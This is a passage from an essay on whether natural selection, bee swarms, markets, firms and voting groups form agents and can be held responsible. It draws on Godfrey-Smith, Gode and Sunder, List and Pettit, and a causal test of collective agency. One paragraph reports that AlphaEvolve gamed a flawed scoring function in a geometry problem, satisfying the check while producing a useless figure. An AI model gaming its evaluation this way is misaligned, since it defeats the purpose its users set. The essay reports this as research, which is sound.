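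Redgrave and colleagues gave an engineering argument for such a switch. If *n* systems each had to suppress all the others directly, the brain would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a central switch, each system needs one connection in and one out, or 2*n*. For 100 systems, that is 200 connections instead of 9,900, and adding another system takes 2 more instead of 200. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose the cells that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine, have trouble starting movements. This fits the proposal, but it would also fit the view that the basal ganglia mainly control how vigorously someone moves.

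The choice between actions such as feeding and fleeing is not much like evolution. If feeding wins, it doesn't leave copies of itself, and fleeing is available again a second later. Price's broad definition would count the choice as selection, because one item comes out of a larger set for a reason, but it doesn't meet the copying requirement in Godfrey-Smith's test.

### Neural Darwinism and the problem of copying

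The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman argued that evolution is a good model for how brains develop and learn. In his theory, which he reviews in *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993), development first produces many different groups of neurons. Experience then strengthens the connections in groups that respond usefully and weakens others. Signals passing back and forth between regions coordinate the groups that remain.

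Francis Crick objected in *Neural Edelmanism* (1989) that selection among groups of neurons is a poor analogy for evolution, because the successful groups don't copy themselves. Selection without copying only leaves a subset of what was there at the start, as when a sculptor removes marble. In the immune system, by contrast, the body produces many different antibodies more or less at random, and a cell multiplies when its antibodies bind to an invader. Godfrey-Smith, who describes this process, thinks the analogy with evolution is weaker for the growing brain, which starts with too many connections and trims the ones that don't serve a useful role.

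Most later theorists accepted the objection. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017) write in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* that experiments have confirmed selection among neurons and their connections during development. But they add that Edelman's theory describes a single round of variation and selection, even if the round takes years, and that "neural Darwinism" is arguably a misnomer. To get real evolution, they built a model that copies patterns of activity instead of the neurons themselves.

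The main version of the model has 20 networks of 200 simulated neurons, each either firing or silent. A network stores patterns in its connections and can usually restore a stored pattern from a damaged version. In each round, every network receives a slightly altered copy of the same pattern and returns a pattern in response. A selection step scores the returned patterns and keeps the best one. The model then sends noisy copies of that pattern back to all the networks and trains some of them to remember it. Errors in recall and copying supply new variants, so the population can reach patterns that no network had stored at the start.

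The model has copying, inheritance and repeated rounds. However, it scores each pattern on its match to a target the researchers chose, and a single step compares all the answers. The process is therefore closer to breeding than to natural selection. A brain solving an unfamiliar problem wouldn't have the answer to compare patterns against, so it would need another way to tell which pattern was better.

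Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, removed the single comparison. Each network competed only with its neighbours, and the one with the better output trained the one with the worse until their signals nearly matched. The population improved its solutions to hard puzzles, including finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It also had a sharp error threshold, a level of noise above which the networks lost what they had accumulated, as in the example with 100 parts. A scoring rule still had to rate each signal. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the brain's reward system might do this, but leave open whether brains copy patterns this way.

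There is good evidence that brains trim and strengthen connections. Computer models show that networks of neurons could also evolve patterns of activity, but there is no evidence that real brains do this. Godfrey-Smith points out that they may not need to. Natural selection can build something that improves by means other than selection, and a person can reject a bad plan by thinking it through, without producing a population of plans or trying any out.

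### Does a brain have an inner decider?

People sometimes use the brain to argue that agency doesn't require a central decider. They argue that a person is an agent even though the brain is just billions of neurons with none in charge, so having nobody in charge doesn't by itself prevent a swarm or a market from being an agent.

The work on the basal ganglia casts doubt on the second step. If Redgrave and colleagues are right, one part of the brain compares the competing actions and selects which of them controls the muscles, which makes it a central decider. It would still be one even though it is itself made of competing neurons, just as a managing director is her firm's central decider even though her brain is made of competing neurons too.

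The brain does support a narrower conclusion, that at some level parts that aren't agents must be enough to make up an agent. On this account, the basal ganglia respond to the strength of incoming signals without understanding what feeding or fleeing is. If every agent needed another agent inside it to decide, the inner agent would need one too, and so on without end.

This rules out the need for an inner agent, but not the need for a central switch. The count of connections doesn't show that agents need a switch either, because it is an argument about efficiency. The bacterium and the firm run by ballot are better evidence that agents can do without one, although people dispute both examples. Even if agents can do without a switch, that would only remove an objection to calling a market an agent. It wouldn't show that a market is one, since a crowd of pedestrians has no central decider either.

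### Survival and foresight in markets

Economists often assume that firms maximise their profits, although managers rarely know enough about the future to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) argued that economists could predict a good deal without this assumption. Firms that make a profit survive, whether they were clever or lucky, and firms that make losses eventually disappear.

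Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, even if none of them planned ahead. Afterwards, people might praise the survivors for their foresight. If someone moved the petrol stations to another road, the economist could predict the new pattern, again without knowing how travellers choose.

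The example also shows that a record of survival proves little. Suppose 1,024 firms toss a coin every year and close if it lands tails. After ten years, about one will still be open, and its owner may believe that a method kept it open. By Godfrey-Smith's test, success in this population depends very little on intrinsic traits. The travellers' survival does depend on a trait, their choice of road, although they got that trait by luck. Real markets contain both kinds of survivor, and to tell them apart we have to look at what the firms did differently and whether it would work again.

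Selection can improve firms over time only if something preserves what worked. Alchian proposed that imitation does this, and he compared it to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), where a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things, play a role similar to genes. A profitable firm can spread its routines by growing or opening branches.

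Copying of this kind is much less reliable than copying DNA. A competitor can see a rival's prices and products, but often not the reasons for its success, and may imitate the wrong thing. New variants are also far from random, because managers try to think of changes that will increase profits. Markets can still be Darwinian, since selection can act on variants however they arise. But foresight and selection both contribute to the result, and we can't tell how much each contributed just from evidence that an industry has become more efficient. Firms in a market are a moderately Darwinian population, and more so where they copy one another's methods accurately and unprofitable firms close.

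### Markets with random traders

Markets also match buyers with sellers and set prices, often within minutes, and this works differently from the survival of firms. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) asked how much a market's success depends on its traders' intelligence. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Some markets had human traders, and others had computer programs that named prices at random, with no memory or strategy.

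Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by the largest gain possible. Across five markets, the human traders averaged 97.6%. Completely random programs averaged 78.3%, and in one market they got only 48.8%. But when the auction prevented the random programs from trading at a loss, their average rose to 98.7%, slightly above the humans' average.

A small example shows why the rule against trading at a loss matters so much. Two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers can supply it at a cost of 4 and 8. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 4, for a gain of 6. If traders ignore their losses and everyone ends up trading, the total gain is 10 + 6 − 4 − 8 = 4, or 67% of the maximum. With the rule, once the best pair has traded, the other two can't make a deal. A different pair might still trade first, but that is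 less likely, because the best pair can agree on any price from 4 to 10, while the other possible pairs can agree only on prices from 8 to 10 or from 4 to 6.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten replied in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997) that random traders do well on this measure but are not good at finding the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder had reported that prices in their random markets moved towards this equilibrium, but Cliff and Bruten showed that the result depended on the shapes of the supply and demand curves in those markets.

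Suppose six sellers each have a cost of 100 and five buyers each value the item at 150. Sellers who paid attention would undercut one another to avoid being left out, until the price was close to 100. Random traders will accept anything between 100 and 150, so their average price stays well above 100. The market is still fully efficient once all five buyers have traded, because the buyer and seller in each trade gain 50 between them whatever the price, though the buyers get less of that gain when the price is higher. Cliff and Bruten then gave the trading programs a simple rule for adjusting their profit margins in response to recent bids and trades, and prices came much closer to the equilibrium.

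Gode and Sunder's random traders didn't evolve, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence that selection can replace intelligence. No trader went out of business or copied another. The auction rules produced the result by accepting some combinations of bids and excluding others. So a market can produce a good allocation without a central decider or anything much like evolution. The reply shows that the traders' own learning still matters for who gains how much.

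### Evolutionary search, where someone writes the criterion

Programmers have used variation and selection to solve problems since the middle of the twentieth century. A recent example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function, which is code that scores any version of the program. The system picks promising versions from a database and asks language models to suggest changes. It then runs and scores the changed versions and adds the good ones to the database for the next round.

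AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A person can check results like these without knowing how the search reached them, because the score measures what the user wants.

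Of all the cases here, AlphaEvolve is the most like evolution in its results, because improvements accumulate over many rounds. Copying is exact except where the system makes a change, and a version's score depends almost entirely on the program itself. Fitness doesn't vary smoothly, since altering one character at random usually breaks the program. The language models help by suggesting changes that are likely to leave the program working, so variation is directed, unlike mutation in nature.

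The system differs most from natural evolution in how variants survive. Other code compares the programs' scores and selects which versions to keep in the database and which to build on, because the programs don't reproduce. This makes the system's retention central in Godfrey-Smith's sense. Nobody picks the winning program by hand, but a person wrote the criterion, much as a breeder decides to keep the cows that give the most milk.

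Writing the criterion doesn't guarantee the outcome its author intended. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues in 2025 on a large collection of mathematical problems, reported that it was very good at exploiting flaws in the scoring code. In one geometry problem, certain distances between the points of a figure had to be equal. The code allowed for tiny differences, and the system kept the differences that small by putting many of the points in almost the same place. The figure met the researchers' criterion but was useless for the problem they wanted to solve. They could fix this by rewriting the code.

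### Chosen and unchosen criteria

Nobody could rewrite the criterion in Gorongosa that way, because it was a by-product of many separate decisions to hunt for ivory. Honeybees' criterion for nest sites is even further removed from choice. A scout's response to a cavity determines how long she dances, but she didn't choose to respond that way. Swarms that moved into cavities too small for their winter stores tended to die, so selection among past colonies shaped the standard that scouts now apply.

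Selection in markets is only partly deliberate. Whether a firm survives depends on what customers buy, and a customer choosing a loaf of bread is rarely trying to decide which bakeries will exist next year. But survival also depends on bankruptcy law, taxes and safety rules, which legislators choose on purpose. A tax on carbon emissions makes high-emission firms less likely to survive, though nobody decides which particular firms should close. In Gode and Sunder's auction, the experiment's designers imposed a rule against trading at a loss, which had a similar effect.

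A criterion can be chosen even when the outcome isn't, and people can choose only part of it. It also matters whether anyone can change the criterion afterwards. A programmer can usually change an evaluation function in an afternoon, and a legislature can usually change a legal criterion in a year or two, but a honeybee can't change the criterion she inherited.

The table compares the cases on these points, with natural selection in the first row.

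| Process | What gets copied | Direction of new variation | Speed | Who set the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, very accurately | Undirected | Generations | Nobody |
| Honeybee swarm | Commitment to a site, but not the site | Scouts search for cavities; no modified copies | Hours to days | Nobody: past selection shaped the scouts' standards |
| Choice of action in a brain | Nothing | The animal's existing repertoire | Fractions of a second | Nobody at first; learning and the person's own aims later change it |
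| Edelman's neural groups | Nothing | Varied wiring, with no modified copies | Days to years | Nobody: evolution shaped the brain's responses to experience |
| Firms in a market | Routines, by imitation and growth, often inaccurately | Partly directed by managers | Years | Customers without intending to, legislators in part deliberately |
| Bids in a double auction | Nothing, if traders are random | Random, or directed if traders learn | Seconds to minutes | The designers of the auction, through its rules |
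| AlphaEvolve | Program code, exactly apart from the changes | Directed by language models | Hours to days | The user who writes the evaluation function |

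## When do many deciders form one agent?

A honeybee swarm looking for a home settles only one question, so its choice can't contradict anything else it has decided. Courts, committees and firms have to settle many connected questions. If their members vote on each question separately, the group can end up with views that can't all be true.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The builder is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it. Judge A thinks both conditions hold. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but the builder kept to it. Judge C thinks the builder broke its terms but the contract was never valid.

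| | Valid contract? | Terms broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court can reach inconsistent conclusions even when each judge is consistent. Legal scholars first described this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts, and Pettit later generalised it to other groups. Larger majorities don't remove it. Suppose liability required three conditions, and a different fifth of a large jury rejected each one. Every condition would have 80% support, but only 40% of the jurors would accept all three and so find the defendant liable.

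### The impossibility result

A natural response is to look for a better voting rule. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule solves the problem in general. They considered rules that turn the members' judgments into judgments of the group, and set three conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member is consistent.
2. It counts all members equally.
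3. It treats all propositions alike. The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be consistent and complete. Complete means that, for each proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its denial. If the agenda includes two premises and the claim that both are true, no rule can meet all of these conditions.

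For a court of three, the builder's case is enough to prove it. Under conditions 2 and 3, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. In this case, every proposition and every denial has either one supporter or two, which leaves four possible rules:

| The rule accepts whatever has | What the court then accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two supporters, but not one | Valid contract, terms broken, not liable | Contradiction |
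| One supporter, but not two | No valid contract, terms kept, liable | Contradiction |
| Either one or two supporters | Every proposition and its denial | Contradiction |
| Neither | Nothing | No verdict |

A group can escape by giving up one of the requirements. Accepting only what every member accepts will often leave it with no verdict, and letting one member decide everything means that members no longer count equally. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) relaxes the first condition instead. It shows that majority voting is consistent if the members can be ordered so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. For example, if Judge C had rejected both premises, the judges could be ordered A, B, C. The majority would then agree with Judge B, in the middle, on every question, and so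 would be as consistent as Judge B. In the original case, no order works. Members of a group may line up like this when they all think in terms of left and right, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Why a group agent has to correct itself

The dilemma matters outside courts too, because groups with purposes have to act on their judgments. Suppose the three members of a housing cooperative vote in March not to raise rents, in June not to borrow, and in September to repair the roof, which they can pay for only by raising rents or borrowing. Each decision could pass with a two-thirds majority even though every member is consistent: one wants to repair the roof with a loan, another wants to repair it with higher rents, and the third doesn't want to repair it. But the cooperative can't carry out all three decisions. If it hires a roofer while keeping to the first two, it won't be able to pay.

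None of the members has made a mistake, so asking them to think more clearly wouldn't help. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes will meet this problem and has to impose the discipline of reason on the collective instead of on its individual members. In September, the cooperative would have to treat its earlier votes as constraints or change one of them. Either way, it would adopt a position that most of its members reject. This is why List and Pettit think that a group agent can't simply add up votes, but also needs some way to notice and resolve conflicts among its judgments.

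They suggest three procedures, which the political theorist Moen describes in *Redundant Group Agency*. Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes on the contract and on the breach, then draws the conclusion from those votes. The court would find the builder liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability. The builder would owe nothing, but the court couldn't say whether that was because there was no valid contract or because nobody broke it. The third procedure, which Pettit favours, is deliberation with feedback. The members see the group judgments their votes produce, discuss them, and change some votes until the group's judgments are consistent.

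None of these procedures needs a central decider. A clerk could apply the premise-based rule without having any opinion about the case, and in deliberation the members settle the group's judgments together. But in each procedure, either a rule or a set of members who look at all the results together responds to how the group's judgments relate to one another.

### Can competition supply the correction?

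Competition between complete sets of judgments can make a group consistent. When political parties compete with whole manifestos, the winning programme is consistent as long as each party's programme is. But the group then adopts one faction's view instead of forming one from everyone's. If each question has its own contest and the more popular answer wins, the group's judgments can again be inconsistent, as in the builder's court.

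A market can go further and correct inconsistencies in its own prices. Suppose people trade tickets that each pay $1 if a statement is true. A ticket on the contract being valid costs 70 cents, one on its terms being broken also costs 70 cents, and one on both costs 30 cents. These prices are inconsistent as probabilities, because two statements that are each 70% likely must both be true at least 40% of the time. A trader can therefore sell one of each 70-cent ticket and buy the 30-cent ticket, which leaves $1.10 in hand. If both statements are true, the trader pays out $2 and collects $1. If only one is true, the trader pays out $1. The trader keeps 10 cents in either case, and the full $1.10 if neither statement is true. Traders who exploit this push the prices of the first two tickets down and the price of the third up until the guaranteed profit disappears.

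So competition can correct an inconsistency without any central decider, because traders profit by removing it, whether or not they care about consistency. However, consistent prices don't guarantee consistent verdicts. If the prices settle at 67, 67 and 34 cents and someone reads every price above 50 cents as a "yes", the answers are yes, yes and no, as in the court. The market also doesn't have to act on its prices, whereas a court has to order payment or refuse it.

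Competition between groups could also explain why many surviving organisations check new decisions against old ones. A cooperative that keeps signing contracts it can't pay for will eventually close, and groups with better procedures may take its place. But an inconsistent group that closes hasn't corrected itself, just as an unfit animal doesn't become fitter by dying. Selection among groups may still favour procedures in one group that work against those in another.

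### Joint action and the individualist reply

People often act together without forming an agent of this kind. List says that villagers who cooperate to provide something that benefits everyone, like workers on strike, may share an intention and all gain from cooperating, but each is still a separate agent. If they dig a well together, we can explain this by saying that each of them wants water and expects the others to help. They have no body of past decisions that the next one has to agree with. If they set up a water board that fixes charges, signs contracts and keeps to its earlier commitments, the board might be a group agent. Joint action can help a group agent work, since the board's members also have to cooperate, but it isn't enough to form one.

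Individualists go further and say that talk about what any group believes or wants is shorthand for facts about its members. Moen supports this view by asking what happens when members vote strategically. Suppose the builder's court uses the premise-based procedure, and Judge B mainly wants the builder not to have to pay. Judge B believes that the contract was valid but votes that it wasn't. Only Judge A now votes that it was, so the court rejects that premise and finds the builder not liable. Officially, the court holds that there was no valid contract, although two of its three judges think there was.

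An observer who treated the court as one agent trying to form true beliefs from the evidence would expect it to accept that the contract was valid, but an observer who knew what Judge B wanted would predict the vote correctly. Moen compares this with a computer whose L key has stopped working after a water spill. Knowing what the key is for no longer helps us predict what it will do, so we have to look at the parts. He concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only in ideal circumstances.

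The objection is strong against the premise-based procedure, which List and Pettit need if the group is to have reasons for its conclusions, but weaker against group agency in general. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge who wants the builder to win has no reason to vote dishonestly. Even when judges vote strategically, the court's decision about damages is the one most of them wanted, so an observer might predict its orders well while being wrong about its stated reasons. How often talk of groups as agents misleads us, and about what, depends on the group, so we need a way to check a particular group and its rules.

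### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes counting a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single goal-directed decision-maker predicts how the group responds to interventions, which are deliberate changes to the group or its circumstances. Predicting the group's behaviour in normal conditions isn't enough, because a model can fit past behaviour and still be wrong about what would happen if something changed.

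Their models have two layers. One contains what happens, such as an action and its result. The other contains the mechanisms behind those events, such as the policy by which someone chooses an action. A mechanism counts as an agent with utility function *U* if, whatever the other mechanisms *c* are, its policy *s* is one that makes expected utility as high as possible:

$$s \in \arg\max_{s'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s',\,c}\,[\,U\,]$$

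Game theorists call this a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Without this requirement, anything would be an agent, just as any behaviour maximises a reward that is always zero.

To compare the detailed model of the group with the simple one, we need two translations. One, *τ*, turns the detailed outcomes *V* into the simple model's terms, and the other, *ω*, does the same for interventions. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention *y* that it covers:

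$$P\big(\tau(V)\mid y\big) \;=\; P^{*}\big(V^{*}\mid \omega(y)\big)$$

Changing the group and then summarising what happened should give the same result as making the corresponding change in the simple model.

Two players with exactly the same goal can still fail the test. Suppose each separately chooses 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate players can also get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes and the simple one has only one, so the pair fails the test. The pair would pass if each player assumed that the other would adapt to their choice, since both would then choose 1. This supports List's claim about the villagers that sharing a goal doesn't make people one agent,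 and that whether they behave like one depends partly on how they reason about each other.

### Two parts that don't seek reward

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic programs, which learn by trial and error. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, so neither aims for reward. But people who use these programs usually think of the whole program as seeking reward.

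Suppose, for example, that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the result is state 0. The probability of a reward is 0.6 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts a reward with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25 for action 0 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the critic's predictions change to 0.45 and 0.20, and the actor switches to action 0.

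In both cases, the program does what a single agent would do if it wanted the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the one-agent model is exact. The model also shows that the program as a whole has an incentive to influence which state comes about, because some states bring more reward. This resolves a puzzle, since a standard way of reading incentives from a diagram of the program suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has such an incentive.

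The result covers changes to the actions, states and rewards, but the simple model leaves out the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always preferred action 0, the actor would choose action 0 even when action 1 brought twice the reward. Anyone who claims that a group is one agent should therefore specify which changes the claim covers. Similarly, a firm might pursue profit reliably until someone falsifies the accounts its managers rely on.

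### Five countries and three ways to vote

The actor and the critic already fit together closely. Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated a looser group, with 1,000 citizens divided among five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If *q<sub>c</sub>* is the pollution of country *c* and *Q* is the world total, the utility of citizen *i* in that country is:

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

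Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but total pollution harms them. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The researchers then lowered *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

The simple model replaces the citizens of each country with one decision-maker whose utility has the same form, with values *A<sub>c</sub>*, *B<sub>c</sub>* and *D<sub>c</sub>*. If each country responds as well as it can to the others, its pollution is:

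$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested its predictions on another 500. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pre-intervention pollution levels. The errors below are sums over the five countries.

| Voting mechanism | Error of the one-agent model | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
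|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under **VCG**, every citizen reports their preferences, and the level with the highest total reported utility wins. Each citizen pays for any loss that their report causes the others, which discourages false reports. Suppose one citizen would gain 5 from a high level instead of a low one, while two others would lose 2 and 1. If everyone reports truthfully, the high level wins and the first citizen pays 3. If the citizen who would lose 2 claimed a loss of 5, the low level would win by 6 to 5. But that citizen would then pay 4 (the first citizen's loss of 5 minus the third's gain of 1) to avoid a loss of only 2.

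The citizens' utilities sum to the same form as the country's utility, so under VCG each country is exactly one agent in this model. The remaining error comes from the network's training. Jørgensen and colleagues call the mechanism unrealistic and use it as a simple benchmark.

Under **median voting**, each citizen names a pollution level and the middle one becomes the policy. Someone who wants less pollution than the middle level gains nothing by naming an even lower level, because the middle stays where it is. A single utility function fits this mechanism less neatly, since an intervention can change which citizen is in the middle. Even so, the one-agent model's error for the largest country, with 412 citizens, was only 0.035, compared with 0.479 for the baseline.

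**Random dictator** picks one citizen from each country at random and sets the level according to that citizen's preferences. The outcome depends on who is picked as well as on the intervention, so a model without data on who was picked can't predict it well.

The simulation has two limits as evidence for group agency. It doesn't answer Moen's objection, because neither of the mechanisms that did well gives citizens a reason to vote dishonestly. The test of median voting is also easier to pass than it looks. The network could assign each country a new ratio *A<sub>c</sub>*/*B<sub>c</sub>* after each intervention, and a ratio of 2(*q<sub>c</sub>* + *QD<sub>c</sub>*/*B<sub>c</sub>*) reproduces any pollution levels exactly. So any voting rule whose result depends on the citizens' preferences in a regular way could score well, even if the country wasn't pursuing anything. For VCG, the algebra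 is enough to answer this question without the simulation. For median voting, a better test would keep one country's preferences fixed, change what the other countries do and check whether that country responds as its preferences require. The researchers used changes of this kind to estimate *D<sub>c</sub>*/*B<sub>c</sub>*, but the figure of 88.6% doesn't measure the responses to them separately.

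Once the dictators are known, each country behaves exactly like one agent, its dictator. The random dictator still scores low because a country does not keep a single set of preferences from one draw to the next.

### When the parts never change their policies

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out group agency in some cases. It concerns a simple model that meets the condition above and in which every possible intervention corresponds to some intervention on the detailed system. It makes two further assumptions about the supposed group agent:

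- The simple model keeps all the distinctions between the inputs to which the group's parts respond.
- Each part has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The group is then not a non-trivial agent. The proof compares any two settings of the rest of the system. The parts have fixed policies, so they respond to each input in the same way in both settings. The simple model doesn't merge any inputs, so the group as a whole also responds to each input in the same way. Its policy therefore never changes, as it would have to for the group to be a non-trivial agent.

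The assumption about inputs is needed because a vague description can make a fixed policy look flexible. Suppose a heater always switches on below 10 °C, but the simple model records only whether a day is "cold", meaning below 15 °C. On cold days, the heater is usually on in a town where those days are about 5 °C and usually off in a town where they are about 12 °C. An observer who knew only that the days were cold might think the heater had adapted to the town.

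A system with a fixed policy can still vary its behaviour, as the heater does when the temperature changes. It can also perform well. Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved nearly all the possible gains in the auction that barred trading at a loss, although the traders and the auction followed fixed rules. If we treat the traders' costs and values as inputs, the proposition implies that this market wasn't a non-trivial agent, however well it allocated the goods. By the same reasoning, a swarm isn't one either if its scouts respond to cavities and dances by inherited rules that stay fixed throughout the search.

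### Fixed variants in a changing mix

Selection often acts on variants that don't change. A tuskless elephant doesn't grow tusks when the hunters leave, and an RNA molecule doesn't copy itself differently because its neighbours do. If the supposed agent is just the collection of variants, each with a fixed policy, the proposition rules it out as an agent. But selection changes the mix of variants, and the mix can respond to circumstances even if no variant does.

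In the earlier example with mutation, type C, the fittest, levelled off at about 79% of the population. If we swapped the fitnesses of A and C, type A would eventually level off at about 79% instead. A model with one decision-maker who always picks the fastest-reproducing type would correctly predict the most common type in both cases. If we count the mix of types as a mechanism that adjusts to their fitnesses, it isn't fixed, so the proposition doesn't apply. The population comes close to passing the test, but the imaginary decision-maker would choose type C every time, not 79% of the time.

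But as with the classification by Kagan and colleagues, the answer depends on how we model the population. If we treat the fitnesses as inputs to a fixed rule, the replicator equation, then the population is like the heater, and the proposition rules out non-trivial agency.

The more favourable model also works only for simple kinds of selection. Without mutation, swapping the fitnesses wouldn't bring back a type that had died out, although a decision-maker could still choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single agent seeking the highest average fitness would make everyone cooperate, but selection leads everyone to defect. The rock-paper-scissors population never settles, so it has no final outcome to compare with an agent's choice. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and don't capture cycles or the process of learning. Selection looks most like one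 agent when variation never runs out and a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common the others are. This is close to the special case in which Okasha thought it might be reasonable to say that selection aims at fitness.

### What a behavioural test leaves out

The causal test treats the group as a black box. Many philosophers require more, for example that the members share intentions or think about one another's states of mind. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim to capture everything in the philosophical concept of agency. A group could pass their test without maintaining its own boundary, which Barandiaran and colleagues require, or without having anyone who could make a promise on its behalf, which Pettit requires.

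The test also doesn't require the agent to be the group itself. A country with the same dictator every year would pass perfectly, because the dictator's preferences would predict its pollution after every intervention. On List and Pettit's account, as Moen explains it, such a country isn't an agent in its own right, since its attitudes are just the dictator's. A country governed by median voting might be equally predictable, although no one person controls it. The difference wouldn't matter for forecasting pollution, but someone who wanted either country to reconsider would have to persuade one person in the first and enough voters to move the median in the second.

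## Can the process itself be held responsible?

Being an agent isn't enough to deserve blame, as the case of the dog that bites a child shows. In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice:

1. The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options in those terms.
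3. It has the control it needs to choose between the options on the basis of that judgment.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses three similar conditions, which he calls moral agency, relevant information and free choice. None of them requires a central decider. He treats them as necessary and sufficient, so anything that meets all three is fit for blame, whether it is a person, a company or something else.

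The third condition is that an agent's judgment can make a difference to what it does. A nurse meets this condition because she can put down the syringe if she sees that a dose is too high. A hurricane has far more power to affect what happens, but it doesn't meet the condition because it has no judgment that could change its path.

### Natural selection, swarms, markets and firms

Suppose a strain of bacteria that resists antibiotics spreads through a hospital and kills several patients. Natural selection explains why the strain spread, but it never faced a choice between the resistant bacteria and the others, so it fails Pettit's first condition. Even under a theory of agency broad enough to count selection as choosing, it would fail the second condition, because the patients' deaths affect the process only if they change how fast the bacteria multiply.

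A bee swarm settles on one site out of several, and its choice can matter morally. It might move into a hollow tree, or into the wall of a school where one pupil is severely allergic to stings. But the scouts do not respond to the danger to the pupil when they assess a cavity, and nobody could explain it to them. Even if the swarm is an agent, it fails the second condition, as the dog does.

In a market, unlike a swarm, the members can make moral judgments. Suppose traders ship grain out of a poor town during a famine because buyers in a rich town pay more, and people in the poor town starve. Every trader may think this is terrible. But the market's prices reflect what buyers will pay, not how badly they need the grain, so the market as a whole has no judgment about whether the shipments are wrong.

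We could try to give the market a way to make moral judgments. Suppose people also trade tickets that pay $1 if an ethics panel later condemns the grain shipments, and the price rises to 90 cents. That looks a little like a collective moral judgment, but the market now fails the third condition, because the ticket price has no effect on the shipments and the grain keeps leaving. To fix that, someone would have to write a rule that stops the shipments when the ticket price passes some level, and people would have to enforce it. The result would be closer to an organised group than to an ordinary market.

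According to List, a firm can meet all three conditions. Many firms have ethics committees and compliance departments that judge what the firm may do. A firm can also find out what harm its plans might cause at least as well as a single person can. Control is the hardest condition to establish, because a firm acts only through people. To test for it, List asks whether the firm could have acted otherwise and whether its own intention made the difference to what happened.

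Suppose a company's board approves a cheap valve that later fails, and an engineer places the order. If the engineer had been ill, a colleague would have ordered the same valve. If the board had rejected the valve, neither of them would have ordered it. The order therefore depended on the board's decision under the company's rules, not on which engineer placed it. But a firm can fail the test if its managers routinely ignore the ethics committee, because it may then make moral judgments without being able to act on them.

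### Harms with too little blame to go round

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry was sloppy at every level. Yet, as List recounts, the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

Pettit uses this case to argue that refusing to blame groups has a cost. We can reconstruct his argument in four steps:

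1. A group can do serious harm even though each member has a good excuse. One member relied on a colleague, another didn't know what the rest were doing, and a third voted on only part of the decision.
2. If we can blame only individuals, the total blame may then be much less than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing.
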